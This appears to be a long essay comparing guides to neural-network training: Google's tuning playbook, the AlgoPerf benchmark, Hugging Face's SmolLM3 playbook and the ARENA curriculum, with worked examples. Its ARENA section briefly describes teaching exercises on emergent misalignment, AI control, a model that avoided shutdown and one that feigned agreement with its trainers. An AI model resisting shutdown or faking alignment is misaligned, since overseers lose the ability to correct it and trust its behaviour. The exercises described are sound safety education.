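If the team switches to ReLU and leaves the learning rate at 0.01, tanh does better, with 6.9 against ReLU's 7.4, because that rate favours the function the team already used. If the team tunes the learning rate for each function, ReLU does better, with 6.1 against 6.6. The activation function is the scientific hyperparameter, and the learning rate has to be a nuisance hyperparameter. If every network in the table has five layers, the number of layers is a fixed hyperparameter, and the result may not hold for a network with fifty.

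Published research has had the same problem. *A Playbook for Tuning Deep Learning Models*, a set of university lecture notes on Google's method, describes experiments by Choi and colleagues (2019) on earlier comparisons of optimisers. When researchers tuned only the learning rate and left the other settings at their defaults, plain gradient descent could outperform Adam. When Choi and colleagues also tuned the other settings, the differences shrank or disappeared. A claim that one optimiser beats another therefore means little without a description of the tuning procedure.

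A hyperparameter's role depends on the question being tested. Godbole and colleagues nearly always treat the learning rate as a nuisance hyperparameter, because its best value changes whenever another setting does. When they test dropout, a regularisation method that randomly switches off units during training, the scientific question is whether to use it, and the dropout rate is a nuisance hyperparameter. They also warn against treating two settings as the same because they share a name. For example, the learning rates that work for Adam and for gradient descent with momentum typically differ by several orders of magnitude.

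With unlimited computing power, an experimenter would treat every hyperparameter except the scientific one as a nuisance hyperparameter. But each additional nuisance hyperparameter requires more runs, so the experimenter has to fix some of them, which limits the conclusion. Godbole and colleagues advise fixing the ones that interact least with the scientific hyperparameter. A beginner doesn't yet know which ones these are, and the playbook can offer only rules of thumb.

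### Which settings to try

A *trial* is one training run with one combination of settings, and a *study* is a set of trials. The nine trials in Karpathy's three-by-three grid cover only three learning rates, while nine random trials cover nine. Grids become more wasteful as hyperparameters are added. With five hyperparameters and three values for each, a grid takes 243 trials and still covers only three learning rates.

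Random points tend to clump. If the range of learning rates is divided into nine equal parts and nine rates are drawn at random, about three of the parts will, on average, be empty. *Quasi-random search* spreads the points out by putting each new one in a gap left by the others. The programs that Godbole and colleagues recommend use a Halton sequence, which in its basic form keeps halving the range of one hyperparameter. The first seven points fall 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8 and 7/8 of the way along. For the next hyperparameter, it divides the range into thirds and then ninths, so that the two don't rise and fall together. If the learning rate runs from 0.0001 to 0.1, with equal space for each factor of ten, the first three trials use about 0.003, 0.0006 and 0.018. Nine such trials still test nine learning rates, and these are spread across the whole range.

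More sophisticated programs use the results so far to choose each new trial. The best known method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the finished trials and uses it to predict where a better setting might lie. Godbole and colleagues use it only at the end, when they know which hyperparameters matter and want the best values for them. While still exploring, they prefer to spread trials evenly, without regard to earlier results. They can then judge the same trials by a different measure later, and an empty region in a plot can't mean that the search avoided it after a few unlucky early runs. Adaptive methods also lose much of their advantage when many trials run at the same time, because they have few finished results to learn from. In their experience, Godbole and colleagues write, such a method rarely beats a quasi-random search with twice as many trials, though they call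 this evidence anecdotal.

The Deep Learning Tuning Playbook gives a rough guide to which Adam hyperparameters to tune. With fewer than 10 trials, it recommends tuning only the learning rate. With 10 to 25, it adds β₁, which controls how long past gradients influence Adam's updates, and with more than 25 it also adds ε, a small constant in the update formula.

### Reading the results

A search can only find values within the range a person chose. Suppose the team in the invented example had tried only learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1. Tanh would have had the lower error, 6.6% against 7.4% for ReLU. But ReLU's best result would have been at the bottom of the range, which suggests that a lower rate might do better. Godbole and colleagues plot every trial's error against each hyperparameter and repeat the study with a wider range if the best points cluster near an edge.

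The Deep Learning Tuning Playbook also recommends looking at how the loss changed during the best few runs, because a single score can hide problems. If the best deep network is overfitting, the playbook advises adding regularisation and running it again before deciding that a shallower network is better. Choosing the trial with the lowest validation error can also mislead. A learning rate that is too small makes training worse, which can reduce overfitting and give that trial the lowest validation error.

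Repeating a run with identical settings gives a different result because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. For ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet, Godbole and colleagues put this *trial variance* at around 0.1 percentage points either way on an error of about 23%. The search adds more variation, since another set of trials might find a better or worse setting. They simulated searches of different sizes by resampling 100 trials of this network and found that even with 20 trials, the gap between a lucky search and an unlucky one was probably larger than the variation between reruns.

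The best trial in a search usually looks better than it is, partly because of luck. If 20 settings are equally good and the results of reruns have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the best of the 20 will look about 0.19 points better than it really is. Godbole and colleagues therefore suggest running the best setting several times before adopting it, though they don't say how many. They also think it is a mistake to demand certainty, and want an improvement to be large enough to justify the complexity it adds. Readers therefore have to judge partly for themselves what counts as "strong evidence".

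### How long to train

Godbole and colleagues advise against treating the number of training steps as a hyperparameter to tune. They give every trial in a study the same number of steps and save copies of the network during training to see when each run performed best. If the best copy always comes from the first 10% of the run, the runs are far too long. If it usually comes from the last 25%, longer runs might help.

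For a network that can fit its training set completely, the Deep Learning Tuning Playbook recommends switching off augmentation and regularisation and trying a range of constant learning rates. The number of steps the fastest run takes to fit the training set is the first guess for how long to train. This guess would be much too high if the range contained only very small learning rates, so the edges of the range matter here as well.

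Large models often keep improving for as long as there is compute to train them. For these, the playbook recommends many short runs to choose the settings, then a few long runs with the best ones. However, the settings that work best in short runs may not work best in long ones. Godbole and colleagues suspect that fixes for early instability are the most likely to carry over, followed by the model's design and then, less certainly, the optimiser's settings. They doubt that the learning-rate schedule will, because a schedule tuned for a short run and then stretched over a long one can easily leave most of the extra steps with a learning rate too small to achieve much.

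### When training is unstable

Every network becomes unstable if the learning rate is high enough, but this is a problem only if it forces the practitioner to use a rate that is too low. To find out whether it does, Godbole and colleagues first try a range of learning rates and note the best, then plot the training loss for rates just above it. If the loss climbs for stretches at those rates, fixing the instability will probably improve the result. Some networks become unstable in the first few steps, then recover but train slowly, and an evaluation every thousand steps will miss this. To catch it, they train for about 500 steps at twice the best learning rate and evaluate at every step.

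The usual remedy for trouble early in training is *warm-up*, raising the learning rate gradually from zero. If a network becomes unstable at a rate of 0.01, Godbole and colleagues would aim for ten times that, 0.1, and try warm-ups of very different lengths to find the shortest that works. A 1,000-step warm-up to 0.1 reaches 0.05 at step 500. In one example, a small change to a single block of an image network made high learning rates unusable, and a 1,000-step warm-up fixed it. Some networks need only 100 steps and others more than 40,000.

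The Deep Learning Tuning Playbook recommends clipping gradients if they suddenly become very large in the middle of a run. It suggests recording the size of the gradient at every step and starting with a cap at the 90th percentile of those sizes, which leaves about nine steps in ten unchanged. If the cap is 4 and a gradient has size 20, the program multiplies it by 4/20, which reduces its size to 4 without changing its direction. Clipping more than half the steps amounts to lowering the learning rate, so the playbook recommends lowering the rate directly in that case. Otherwise, it treats a lower rate as a last resort, after trying another optimiser or a better-behaved network design.

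### The dispute over batch size

Godbole and colleagues choose the batch size for training speed, not for its effect on validation results. In their view, the best choice is often the largest batch the hardware can handle, provided that larger batches make training faster. They would not use smaller batches to reduce overfitting, whereas Karpathy does.

Their evidence comes from *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018), for which Shallue, Lee and colleagues trained 168,160 networks on 35 combinations of data, model and optimiser, tuning the learning rate and momentum separately for every batch size. As the batch grew, the number of steps needed to reach a given error fell in proportion at first, then more slowly, and finally not at all. They found no evidence that larger batches necessarily made the final network worse.

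"Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training" (2018) traced many earlier reports that larger batches do harm to the way researchers had set up the comparison. With 50,000 photographs and ten passes through the data, a batch of 100 gives the network 5,000 steps and a batch of 1,000 gives it 500. The larger batch may look worse because the network was updated a tenth as many times. If both get 5,000 steps, the larger batch has the advantage, because the network sees ten times as many examples. Other researchers had tuned the learning rate for a small batch and then used a rule of thumb to set it for larger ones. In the 2018 experiments, the best learning rate did not reliably follow any of the popular rules.

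One experiment partly supports Karpathy. When Shallue and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with batches above 16,384, they could not reach the target error within their budget until they added label smoothing, a form of regularisation that trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to a percentage point for large batches and had no noticeable effect for small ones. They had already tried two other kinds of regularisation without success. So the noise in small batches does seem to regularise, and finding a substitute for it at large batch sizes may take work.

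The contradiction is therefore smaller than it looks. Godbole and colleagues agree that changing only the batch size will often change the validation result, but they claim that the difference usually disappears after retuning the other hyperparameters. Karpathy's advice is a reasonable shortcut for someone with one processor and time for three more runs. When a team is comparing two models, though, choosing a batch size for its side effects makes the comparison harder to interpret.

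The evidence is also limited. Dahl and Shallue worked on both the playbook and the 2018 study, so the study is not an independent check. Its cleanest test of final quality comes from networks that trained until they stopped improving, but these learned small, simple image datasets. With a language model, the team ran out of time before the results levelled off, and the largest computing budget gave the lowest error. The study did not include Adam, an optimizer many people now use.

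The playbook advises retuning after changing the batch size, and recent comparisons suggest that this may need to include the choice of optimiser. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wen and colleagues (2026) that, with large batches, optimisers that treat each matrix of parameters as a whole consistently beat those that treat every parameter separately. Semenov and colleagues (2025) found that a different group, which relies heavily on averages of past gradients, did particularly well with large batches.

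### AlgoPerf and tuning by fixed rules

The playbook relies on human judgement in every round, whereas AlgoPerf, a benchmark that Dahl and others proposed in 2023, allows much less. Entrants submit a complete training method, including the rules for choosing its settings, and the organisers run it on a range of tasks, such as recognising images and speech, translating text and predicting clicks on advertisements. The score depends on how quickly the method reaches a set validation result on fixed hardware. The only thing entrants may choose separately for each task is the batch size, so that they can make good use of the hardware. Three of the playbook's authors helped create the benchmark, which reflects the same concerns about unfair comparisons.

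*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reported the first competition, which had 18 entries from ten teams. One set of rules allowed limited tuning. Entrants named the range for each hyperparameter beforehand, and the organisers drew five combinations by quasi-random search and counted the fastest successful one. They repeated this five times and took the median. The other set allowed no free tuning, so a method had to use the same settings everywhere or adjust them during the timed run.

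Among entries given five tuning trials, Distributed Shampoo won. This optimiser accounts for how the gradients of different parameters vary together, and it was about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a well-tuned relative of Adam. Among entries without free tuning, Schedule-Free AdamW won. It was about 8% faster than its own baseline and was the only entry to beat it. On the seven tasks that both completed, it was also about 10% faster than the baseline that had five trials, which is promising for someone with one machine.

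But the organisers had already given each task a target that they knew a network could reach and a time limit that indicated how long training should take. A practitioner with a new problem would have to work out both. No entry reached the target on every task, and only one reliably did so for ResNet-50.

Fixed rules also still rely on human judgement, because somebody has to decide where a program should search for good settings. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, describe the source of that decision as "the mysterious well of expert intuition". They tested methods that promise to remove the learning rate altogether. With the default settings from the original papers or code, only one method reached any target, and only on one of eight tasks. They then tried 200 combinations of the remaining settings at a time, looking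 for one that worked on all the tasks. The two best methods improved greatly but were still not clearly better than ordinary relatives of Adam given the same search, so removing the learning rate had not made the other settings noticeably easier to choose.

The second round of AlgoPerf results, from September 2026, indicates how much slower training is with one set of settings for every task. Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each of several optimisers on nine tasks. For NAdamW, a variant of Adam, the best single combination achieved about 66% of the average speed from picking the best combination for each task. Picking the best of 100 for each task slightly overstates the benefit of tuning, because the best of many equal trials looks better than it is, but the gap is large. The best learning rates hardly overlapped even between two networks trained on the same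 speech recordings. An updated version of Schedule-Free AdamW won again, reaching the target on six of the nine tasks.

The AlgoPerf results show that a good default can save a lot of work and that tuning for the particular task is still worthwhile. They don't measure what a skilled person adds, because AlgoPerf has no human tuners.

### Whether newer optimisers have dated the advice

The playbook was meant to be a living document, but Google's web edition was last updated in August 2023. It gives formulas for gradient descent, with and without momentum, and for Adam and its close relatives, but not for Muon, which dates from 2024. Unlike Adam, Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once and evens out the step so that a few dominant directions don't take up most of it.

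Muon's results depend heavily on tuning. In the 2026 AlgoPerf ranking, which allowed no tuning for individual tasks, it came sixth of 13. It came first when Kasimbeg and colleagues made the targets 12% easier, so it had narrowly missed some of the original ones. It was the fastest of the four optimisers they compared using the best settings for each task, but its best single combination of settings for all tasks kept only 47% of that speed. Better settings alone raised the score of one version of the code from 0.31 to 0.42, more than it had gained from engineering work that made each step faster.

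Another entry, AdEMAMix, shows how easy it is to credit the wrong part of a method. It adds a long-term average of past gradients to AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and one version came second. But that version phased in the average over 500,000 steps, and no task ran for much more than 113,000. The average had hardly taken effect, so the result mostly reflected a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the average came twelfth. The best protection against this kind of mistake is a comparison with a properly tuned simple baseline, which Godbole and colleagues insist on.

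The playbook's advice to start with the most popular optimiser has aged less well. It saves beginners from spending time on methods nobody around them knows how to tune, but it can also keep them on an older method when a better one exists. Shampoo's win under a five-trial limit suggests the better one need not be hard to tune. The playbook's confident claim that training needs a learning-rate schedule also looks less secure, since Schedule-Free AdamW replaces the usual decay with a running average of the parameters and has now won twice. The playbook's caution about short runs has held up, as Wen and colleagues found that Muon did best in shorter runs but that two other new optimisers overtook it in longer ones.

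## Hugging Face's Smol Training Playbook (2025): advice told through one training run

Unlike Godbole and colleagues' guide to choosing settings, Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) follows a single project from start to finish. A team at the company wrote it after building a small language model called SmolLM3, and most of the advice comes with an account of what the team tried, what broke and how they found the cause. They published it on 30 October 2025 and updated it in early 2026.

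The team shares Godbole and colleagues' complaint about tidied-up research papers, and one member, Tunstall, repeats it in the abstract for the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*.

### The size of the run

The team pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. This took nearly a month on 384 H100s, Nvidia processors (GPUs) for AI work, in 48 machines with eight GPUs each.

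The team calculated how many GPUs it needed with simple arithmetic. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so training 3 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²³ operations. An H100 can theoretically do 720 trillion operations a second, but the team expected to get about 30% of that. At that rate, one GPU does about 5.2 × 10²⁰ operations in four weeks, so finishing in that time would take about 379 GPUs.

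| Phase | GPUs and days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 384 for 30 days | 276,480 |
| Small experiments before the run | 192 for 15 days | 69,120 |
| Small experiments during the run | 192 for 10 days | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384 for 3 days, 192 for 4 days | 46,080 |
| Total | | 437,760 |

Someone who budgeted only for the main run would have needed 58% more computing time than planned. Collins wanted physicists to publish figures like these.

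### Whether to train at all

The playbook opens with arguments against training a model. According to Hugging Face, many projects fail because nobody needed the model. In a typical case, a team gets 100 GPUs for three months, picks a model size arbitrarily and trains on whatever data it has, and six months later nobody uses the result.

The team therefore asks why it should train a model before deciding what kind. It accepts three main reasons: a research question that requires a new model, a product that existing models cannot support, or a gap among open models. A product might need its own model if its material is very specialised, it has to run on unusual hardware, or a regulator wants proof of what went into the model. The test is to spend a few days building on a strong open model, using prompts, tools or further training. If the result still falls short, training from scratch probably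 makes sense. Cost alone rarely justifies training from scratch, since even further training on 1 trillion tokens is cheaper than starting again with 10 trillion.

Much of SmolLM3's design followed from its purpose. It had to run on phones, which have little memory. That ruled out a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token but has to keep all of them in memory. The team had about three months, so it also avoided newer hybrid designs that would have needed more exploration.

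The opening chapter's three reasons for training a model don't include learning how to do it, so a beginner who took the chapter literally would never start. This is odd in a teaching document, especially since the team calls language-model training a matter of learning by doing and thinks a group that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year.

### Ablation as a decision rule

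An *ablation* is a short experiment that changes only one thing about a working baseline. The team starts from a proven design, such as one of Meta's Llama models, and follows one rule: "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." A change passes if it improves the abilities the team cares about, or if it brings another benefit, such as faster output or lower memory use, without reducing performance by more than the team has agreed to accept. The team adds each change that passes to the baseline and tests the next one against the updated version.

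The team tested most design questions by training a model with about 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens of text. One such experiment took a day and a half on eight GPUs, about 300 GPU-hours. The team tested data and some other settings by training the full 3-billion-parameter model on 50 or 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the tokens in the main run.

One change that passed was sharing the model's *embeddings*. A language model needs a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and another that turns the final list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and lists of 2,048 numbers, each table has about 263 million parameters. A model can save one table by using the same numbers for both jobs. The team trained three versions:

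| Embeddings | Layers | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared table | 16 | 1.2 billion | The baseline |
| Two tables | 16 | 1.46 billion | About the same, except on one benchmark |
| Two tables | 12 | 1.2 billion | Worse than both |

The first two rows show that sharing makes the model 18% smaller and barely hurts performance. The third row shows that, at a fixed size, adding four layers helps more than adding a second table. The team kept the shared table for SmolLM3. Larger models rarely use a shared table because the tables are a smaller fraction of their parameters, about 3% in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

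The SmolLM3 team rejected a published recommendation to make computer code 25% of the training text. Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) had recommended that share after finding that code also helps with reasoning in ordinary language. When the team tried it, the model did significantly worse on three English benchmarks, which test common sense, school science and general academic knowledge. With 10% code, it did no better on these benchmarks than with none. The team included 10% anyway because it wanted a model that could write programs, an ability the ablation did not measure.

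Other teams work in much the same way but choose different sizes for their experiments. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open collection of training text, describes experiments that stopped at 150 billion tokens because full runs would have cost too much. *SmolLM2* (2025), on SmolLM3's predecessor, used 350 billion tokens for each dataset it compared. *BTLM-3B-8K* (2023), on another model with 3 billion parameters, tested changes on a model with 111 million parameters, 27 times smaller. Together, the changes improved the loss by 5.36%.

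Hugging Face confidently rules out a change that does harm at small scale, but wants more evidence for one that helps. For example, the developers of the MiniMax models tested a form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, that needs less compute. It looked promising in small experiments but was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at larger scale.

The rule can be unfair to the new version because it keeps everything else constant, as with the learning rate in the invented ReLU and tanh comparison. The team recognises this for optimisers and says that each needs its own search, but its general rule is still to change one thing. The rule also leaves each team to decide how big a difference must be to count. The 1-billion-parameter models answered up to 1,000 questions per benchmark. On 1,000 questions, a model that gets 60% right has a standard error of about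 1.5 percentage points, so a one-point gain is weak evidence of improvement by itself.

### A collapse in speed

Within hours of launch, the number of tokens processed per second fell steeply, and more sharp drops followed. At half speed, the month-long run would have taken two months.

None of the ablations had behaved like this, so the team listed what was different. The program was now reading the full 24 terabytes of data and was set to run for millions of steps instead of thousands, and the hardware might have deteriorated. Neither the amount of data nor the number of steps should affect speed, so the team suspected the hardware first.

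The monitoring records showed that the big drop coincided with slow reads from disk. The data was on a storage system, shared with other teams, that moved less frequently used files to remote storage when space ran out. In the middle of the run, it started moving parts of the training data, and the program had to wait for them to be fetched back. The team copied all the data onto each machine's own disks. It also kept a spare machine with the data already loaded, because copying everything to a replacement took an hour and a half.

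The drops continued and became sharper, but this time the monitoring showed nothing unusual. The team ran the program on a single machine and saw the same drops, whichever machine it picked, so a faulty GPU or a bad connection between machines couldn't be the cause. With storage and hardware eliminated, the only remaining possible cause was the number of steps. When the team set the program to run for 32,000 steps instead of 3.2 million, the drops shrank.

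Most of a training program processes each batch the same way regardless of the run's length. The most likely exception was the *dataloader*, the part that fetches the text. The team read its code and found that it built one giant index, which grew with the number of steps and took up more and more memory. SmolLM2 had used a different dataloader, and nobody on the team had tried this one in a large run. When they switched back to the old dataloader, the drops disappeared.

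The old dataloader made the loss noisier, however. This reminded the team of a bug from a few years earlier, when their program had shuffled documents but not the sequences within a batch. The same bug was back, so one long, low-quality code file could fill an entire batch. They shuffled the sequences in advance, which took about an hour, and relaunched.

### A bigger model that did worse

For two days the SmolLM3 run looked healthy, with the loss falling and no problems in the logs. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared the model's benchmark scores with those of SmolLM2 at the same point in its training. SmolLM3 was doing worse, even though it had better data and 3 billion parameters to SmolLM2's 1.7 billion.

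The team had already tested each change to the design and the data, so it turned to the few untested differences in the training software. The most obvious was *tensor parallelism*, splitting each layer's parameters between GPUs. SmolLM2 had fitted on one GPU, but each copy of SmolLM3 needed two. The team trained a model of SmolLM2's size using SmolLM3's setup, with and without the split. The split version had a higher loss and lower scores throughout.

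The team then compared the parameters from the two runs and traced the problem to both GPUs using the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random starting parameters. If a layer of four units is split across two GPUs with the same seed, the third and fourth units can start as copies of the first and second. A large network with this fault still learns, but less efficiently. The team fixed it by adding each GPU's number to the seed, which changed a couple of lines of code.

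To confirm the repair, the team repeated the comparison, and this time the split and whole versions matched. It also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SmolLM2's recipe, which, as expected, did better than SmolLM2 and worse than SmolLM3. The diagnosis took less than a day. The team then restarted the run from the beginning, because it expected the faulty model to end up about as good as SmolLM2 while using almost twice the compute.

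The 3-billion-parameter ablations had not revealed the bug because every run had it. An ablation compares two runs, so a fault in both is easy to miss. Karpathy's checks would probably not have revealed it either, since a network with duplicated units can still start at the expected loss and memorise a few examples.

The bug may also have affected the team's earlier choice of optimizer. A well-tuned Muon had beaten AdamW on the 1-billion-parameter model but often became unstable at 3 billion, so the team chose AdamW. Hugging Face now says the parallelism bug may have caused that instability, though the team hasn't confirmed this.

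A later bug could be found only by talking to the model, because it didn't affect the benchmark scores. After pretraining, the team taught the model to follow instructions, including instructions to play a character. But when they asked it to act like a pirate, it ignored the request. The bug had deleted the instructions to play a character from every training example. Fixing it left the scores unchanged.

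### What a diagnosis teaches that a checklist does not

A checklist based on the first two failures would include testing the dataloader with the real number of steps and giving each GPU its own seed. Both precautions are useful but protect only against known faults. The team goes through its own checklist before every launch, and the two failures still happened afterwards.

The full account shows what to do when the fault isn't on the list. In the first failure, the team found and fixed a real storage problem, but the symptom had a second cause. A reader who knows only the answers might stop after the first repair. The account also shows why testing on one machine was a good choice, since one small experiment ruled out all the hardware at once. In the second failure, the team was quick because, before anything went wrong, it had saved copies of SmolLM2 from throughout its training and tested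 nearly everything else.

This way of working can help with faults that the playbook doesn't mention. *NVIDIA NemoTron and Automodel Bug-hunting*, one developer's account, describes a bug in Nvidia's AutoModel software. When training a network from scratch, the program reserved memory for the parameters but didn't write initial values into it, so training started from whatever the memory already held. Comparing the starting parameters with those of a correct run, as the SmolLM3 team did, would show the problem immediately, while advice about seeds would not have helped.

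Still, readers don't have to diagnose the problems themselves. The playbook gives the cause a few paragraphs after the symptom, so they never have to choose a test and find out that it was the wrong one. They could get some practice by stopping at each heading that begins with "Mystery" and writing down what to try next, but they would still lack the team's experience. The team recognised the noisy loss because they had dealt with a similar bug before, but a reader has only a short description of that bug and may not recognise the curve it produces.

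Meta's 2022 logbook for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, is a rawer record than the playbook. Engineers wrote it during training, noting failed machines, restarts and times when the loss shot up and they tried a lower learning rate. They didn't yet know which of their guesses were right, so a reader can see the kind of confusion that Hugging Face's team edited into a story. But nobody went back to explain which entries mattered, so a beginner will probably learn more from the playbook.

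### The limits of one team's story

The team wrote the playbook with hindsight, publishing it almost four months after *SmolLM3* (2025), Hugging Face's 8 July post announcing the model. The team says it chose to tell an organised story instead of listing everything it did, so some dead ends are probably missing. The playbook also contains mistakes. The text gives 20 days for the ablations before the run, but the table gives 15, which matches its GPU-hours. The account of the speed problem swaps the headings for the short-run and long-run settings, so a reader who copied them would get the opposite result.

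The playbook is also about one team and one size of model. The team's software could not yet train mixture-of-experts models, so the playbook's advice on them comes mostly from other groups' papers.

Few readers could afford to repeat the project. When kashifr (2025) posted *The Smol Training Playbook* on the technology forum Hacker News, one reader guessed that SmolLM3 had cost $3–5 million, including a dozen engineers for three months, and asked how much experience the team had beforehand. The team had already trained two versions each of StarCoder, a model for code, and SmolLM, so the project can't show how a novice team would do with the same advice.

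Parts of it need only modest compute, though. A single ablation takes about 300 GPU-hours, and the most informative test in the speed problem needed only one machine. An instructor could reproduce the seed bug in a much smaller model on two GPUs and have students look for it.

Readers' responses are better evidence of how the playbook reads than of what it teaches. *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a blogger's summary, praises it as an honest look at a messy process, but that shows only one reader's reaction. Other researchers do reuse the team's settings. The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) all follow the SmolLM2 recipe, with a learning rate of 0.003 for the two smaller sizes and 0.0005 for the largest. Reusing settings saves a lot of work, but it doesn't require anyone to run an ablation or diagnose a fault. Hugging Face recommends borrowed settings only as a starting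 point, because the original teams tuned them for different data and sometimes never rechecked them.

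## ARENA: how a curriculum of guided exercises works

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) makes learners do more of the work than Hugging Face's playbook does, where readers follow other people's diagnoses. It mainly uses guided exercises to train people for technical jobs in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. The exercises are free online. ARENA also runs a course in London, where about 30 people at a time work through them for four weeks and then spend a week on a project.

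### From a bootcamp in Berkeley

ARENA grew out of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran twice in 2022. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Redwood announced the first run in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021), which offered about 20 people three weeks of intensive teaching. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, who had co-founded the programming school App Academy. According to *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp*, participants could expect about eight hours of pair programming a day, plus lectures and reading, and not everyone would finish the material. Redwood has no plans to run MLAB again but shares the curriculum on request.

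ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, and his colleagues drew on MLAB and Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum. *ARENA 2.0* (O'Rourke and McDougall) describes the second course, which lasted six weeks in the summer of 2023. The course's interpretability chapter came largely from Neel Nanda's open-source material. ARENA has run eight courses and scheduled the ninth for 5 October to 6 November (ARENA, 2026).

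ARENA says it published its materials because it had far more applicants than places. For the eighth course, in May and June 2026, ARENA received 571 applications and 27 people started. Most people who want to take ARENA will therefore have only the exercises, without the teachers or other participants.

### The chapters in 2026

ARENA's exercises come as notebooks, documents that mix explanation with code the reader can run. In 2026 ARENA released what it called the "biggest ever expansion" of its material.

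| Chapter | What learners do | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Fundamentals | Build image networks and optimisers, and write the code that computes gradients | No major additions announced |
| 1. Transformers and interpretability | Build GPT-2, an early language model, and study how such models compute their outputs | Linear probes, activation oracles, attribution graphs |
| 2. Reinforcement learning | Train programs by rewarding good actions, and train language models on human ratings | Training on rewards that a program can check, such as correct answers in mathematics |
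| 3. Evaluations | Write tests of what language models can and will do, and build agents | AI control, which means getting safe work out of a model that may not be trustworthy |
| 4. Alignment Science | Repeat recent experiments on badly behaved models | The whole chapter |

The three new interpretability topics are all methods for studying a model's internals. A linear probe is a simple classifier used to predict one fact, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. An attribution graph maps which parts of a model influenced a particular output. Learners first build these graphs from scratch, then use a library that automates most of the process.

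McDougall wrote the Alignment Science chapter, which has five sets of exercises. *New ARENA material*, the post announcing them, says each takes one or two days. One set covers emergent misalignment, where a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. In another, learners study a model that avoided being shut down and one that pretended to share its trainers' aims, and ask whether a more innocent explanation, such as confusion, is possible. The other sets cover the written reasoning of language models, the characters they adopt, and programs that question a model to bring out bad behaviour.

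The London course is no longer than before and has no separate week for the new chapter. Participants cover some of it during the interpretability week, which was already full. In the eighth course, some people reported that they or others had finished only about half of that week's intended material.

### Finding induction heads

In one of the best-known ARENA exercises, learners find *induction heads*. GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind today's language models. It processes text as tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, and its smallest version has 12 layers with 12 *attention heads* each. At each token, a head assigns attention weights that sum to 1 across that token and the earlier ones, then copies information from the tokens it attends to.

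An induction head completes patterns that have already appeared in a text. If the text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, the head attends from the second "Harry" to "Potter" and raises the probability that "Potter" comes next. This depends on a head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the identity of the one before it so that the induction head can find the token marked as following "Harry". The first layer therefore can't contain an induction head, and a learner who finds one there has probably made a mistake.

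"Harry Potter" is a poor test because a model could predict "Potter" from its training data, without using an earlier mention of the name. Learners therefore generate a sequence of random tokens, say 50, and feed it to the model twice in a row. The model can't have memorised a pattern in random tokens, so it can predict the second copy only by using the first.

The first check is the loss on the first copy. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of ln(50,257) = 10.8. A trained model usually has a higher loss, because it was trained to predict sensible text, not random tokens. For example, with a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a loss of ln(4) = 1.39, while a model that gives one token a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each has an average loss of (0.36 + 3 × 2.30)/4 = 1.82 on random tokens. So a loss somewhat above 10.8 is normal,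 and one far below it suggests that the tokens are not random.

The loss should fall steeply on the second copy, to below 1 if the model is right about half the time or better. It should still be high for the first token of that copy, because nothing earlier in the sequence indicates that a repeat is coming.

The next step is to find the heads responsible. With a sequence of only four tokens, x q m k x q m k, three kinds of head are easy to tell apart by where they attend from the second q:

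| Kind of head | Attends mainly to | Induction score |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | The second x, just before it | Near 0 |
| Duplicate-token head | The first q | Near 0 |
| Induction head | The first m, just after the first q | Near 1 |

The induction score is a head's average attention from each token in the second copy to the token after its counterpart in the first copy. Learners calculate it for all 144 heads and look for high values. With 50 tokens in each copy, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, so a score of 0.6 is high.

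### The parts of an exercise

An ARENA exercise begins with an explanation of the idea and of why researchers care about it. ARENA then supplies part of the code and leaves a function for the learner to finish. A simplified version of the one for induction scores could look like this:

```python
def induction_score(pattern, n):
    """pattern[i, j] is the attention from position i to position j.
    Position 0 holds a start marker. After it come n random
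    tokens, then the same n tokens again.
    Return the average attention from each token in the second
    copy to the token after its earlier copy."""
    raise NotImplementedError
```

The last line stops the program with an error until the learner replaces it. The hard part is working out which cells of the table to average. With n = 50, the token at position 60 is a copy of the one at position 10, so an induction head at position 60 attends to position 11, which is 49 (n − 1) positions back.

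A learner who uses 50 instead of 49 measures attention to the earlier copy itself and will find the duplicate-token heads. GPT-2 has some of those too, so the output would look convincing, with a few high scores among many low ones. This is a silent failure like those Karpathy warned about, and a test can catch it. One possible test runs the function on two invented attention tables. The function should return 1 for a head that always attends to the right place and 0 for a perfect duplicate-token head. With the off-by-one error, it returns 0 and 1 instead.

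A learner who is stuck can open a hint, for example that the cells lie along a diagonal of the table. Below the hint is the solution, also folded away until the learner clicks on it:

```python
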